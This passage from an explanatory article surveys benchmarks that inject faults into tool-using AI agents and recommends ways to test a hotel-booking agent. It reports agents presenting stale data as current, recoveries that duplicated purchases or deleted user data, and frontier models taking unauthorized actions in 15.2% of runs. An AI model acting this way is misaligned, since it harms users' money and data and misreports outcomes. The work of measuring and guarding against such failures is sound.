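*ReliabilityBench* (Aayush Gupta, 2026) comes closest to the hotel example, since its 20 tasks include booking flights and ordering products. It reports that agents passed 98.75% of the runs in which timeouts were the only fault. But the software simulates a timeout by returning an error without running the tool, so a retry is always safe. If the tool had run and only the reply had been lost, the same retries could have bought duplicate tickets. The benchmark includes stale data as a fault, but doesn't test it in the experiments that isolate single faults.

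*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) places a program between browser agents and websites to replace normal pages with errors. On WebArena, a collection of simulated websites, network errors cut the success rate of an agent using GPT-4o from 12.4% to 3.7%. Telling the agent to refresh the page after an error raised the rate to 7.1%. Refreshing a search page is harmless, but refreshing after submitting a payment form can submit it again. WAREX measures only success, time and cost, not repeated submissions.

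AgentChaos injects faults into the language model's replies instead of the hotel's. It offers 65 fault settings and reports that success rates fell by up to about 50 percentage points. A garbled model reply can stop a purchase before the harness sends anything, but it doesn't create a booking with an unknown outcome.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records an agent's run with its real tools, then replays the tools' responses with one of them changed. Developers can then fix the agent and test it against the same fault. Across five agents, the average pass rate was 86% for timeouts but 50% for stale data. In one stale-data case, the user asked for India's current population and a tool returned the 2011 census figure. Three of the five agents presented it as current, although the tool's response included the year.

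On stale data, the weakest agent stayed at 3 or 4 passes out of 10 whatever the researchers tried. On timeouts, adding automatic retries raised it from 3 to 10 out of 10, and AgentCheck counts the retry as a successful fix. *When Tools Fail* (2026) also counts retrying after a temporary fault as a valid recovery. A developer who tunes a booking agent to do well on such tests could easily make it more likely to book twice.

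### Failures that nobody injected

Tests that inject faults also can't measure how often agents cause harm after ordinary errors. Trofimov and Novikov studied recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which agents act by writing code. Sometimes the code failed after completing part of its work, and the agent rewrote it and continued. In a sample of 143 such cases, 30 recoveries left lasting harm. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimated a rate of 24.6% (95% interval: 15.6% to 34.4%).

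Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated something. In the rest, the agent deleted the user's data or made an error that wasn't a repeat, such as ordering the wrong product. Across a larger set of cases, a detector that looked for repeated calls found 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all harmful recoveries. The hotel test should therefore compare the ledger with the user's whole instruction, not just search the ledger for repeats.

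The 24.6% probably doesn't describe current shopping agents. One small open model accounted for more than half of the 143 cases, and only 9 of the 200 episodes in the original sample used models from 2026. But newer models also cause harmful side effects, including outside recovery. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. In 15.2% of the runs, the agent took an action the user had not authorized, such as changing the wrong item. This rate varied nearly fivefold between models that completed similar shares of their tasks.

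*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its mix of injected faults on problems found in 1,774 software projects that use the Model Context Protocol, to make the faults more realistic. Public reports don't necessarily reflect how often each fault occurs, so the paper calls the result a stress test. A company that already runs a booking agent can base the mix on its own records of timeouts and errors.

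### From a sandbox to real money

Payment companies offer sandboxes, test versions of their services that accept special card numbers and move no real money. A developer can use one to check that the agent handles a declined card correctly or that the payment service recognizes a repeated key.

A payment sandbox usually doesn't include the hotel, so it has no other guests competing for the last room, no price changes and no outdated list of reservations. It may answer faster and more reliably than the live service, and it can't fully reproduce a bank's fraud checks or a refund that takes a week. The developer therefore has to connect it to a simulated hotel and add delays and lost replies. Even then, it helps to start with tools that can't buy anything. Mazumder and Lia warn that AgentCheck makes real tool calls during its first run and should be used only with read-only or sandboxed services.

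A presentation published by MIT PSAS (2026), a system safety group, proposes delaying an agent's calls to bank systems by five seconds under heavy load, then checking both the agent's logs and the bank's systems. In its example of a failure, the user sees a timeout and no transaction goes through at the bank. For purchases, the case where the user sees a timeout but the bank has made the payment matters just as much. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends running fault tests on agents at least monthly, with written pass criteria for each test.

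When the agent starts to spend real money, a low cap limits the damage. For example, the developer could give it a separate card with a total limit of 500 euros and allow only refundable rooms. A duplicate charge of 380 euros would then be declined, though the developer should still check every declined payment for a second reservation.

A small live trial can't replace injected faults. If one booking in 1,000 loses its reply, a trial of 300 live bookings has a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of including no lost replies, and so of never testing how the agent behaves after one.

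### Daily reconciliation

Once the agent is in use, the developer should check its purchase records, the hotel's bookings and the bank's transactions against each other every day. This can reveal double deliveries without relying on the agent's own account of what it did.

| Agent's purchase record | Hotel | Bank | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One completed purchase | One booking | One charge | The purchase worked |
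| One purchase with an unknown outcome | One booking | One charge | A lost reply or a late commit |
| One completed purchase | Two bookings | Two charges | A double delivery or an unsafe retry |
| One completed purchase | One booking | Two charges | The hotel or its payment company charged twice |
| One completed purchase | No booking | One charge | The hotel canceled without a refund, or the request took effect only in part |
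| No purchase | One booking | One charge | The user booked the room, or the agent acted outside its records |

The software should match the hotel's bookings by the reference the harness sent with the request. Bank records are harder to match, because the hotel may appear under its parent company's name and currency conversion can change the amount. The software should also compare the price and cancellation terms. Otherwise, a single booking at 430 euros would look correct in all three sets of records.

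A missing charge isn't necessarily a mistake, since many hotels charge on arrival and card payments can take days to settle. The software should keep the purchase open and compare it again each day until the charge is due. It should also include pending card authorizations in the comparison, because a duplicate may appear there first.

When the outcome of a request is unknown, the money for it should stay reserved, as with a shared budget. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a system for controlling companies' agents, follows this rule and requires evidence from the outside service before it records the request as committed. Its developers have not yet built the production version of that check or full crash recovery.

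Each mismatch can also become a new test case. If the records show that a travel site sometimes confirms bookings 20 minutes late, the developer can add that delay to the simulated hotel. The daily comparison also shows how often each fault happens in real use, which the simulation can't.
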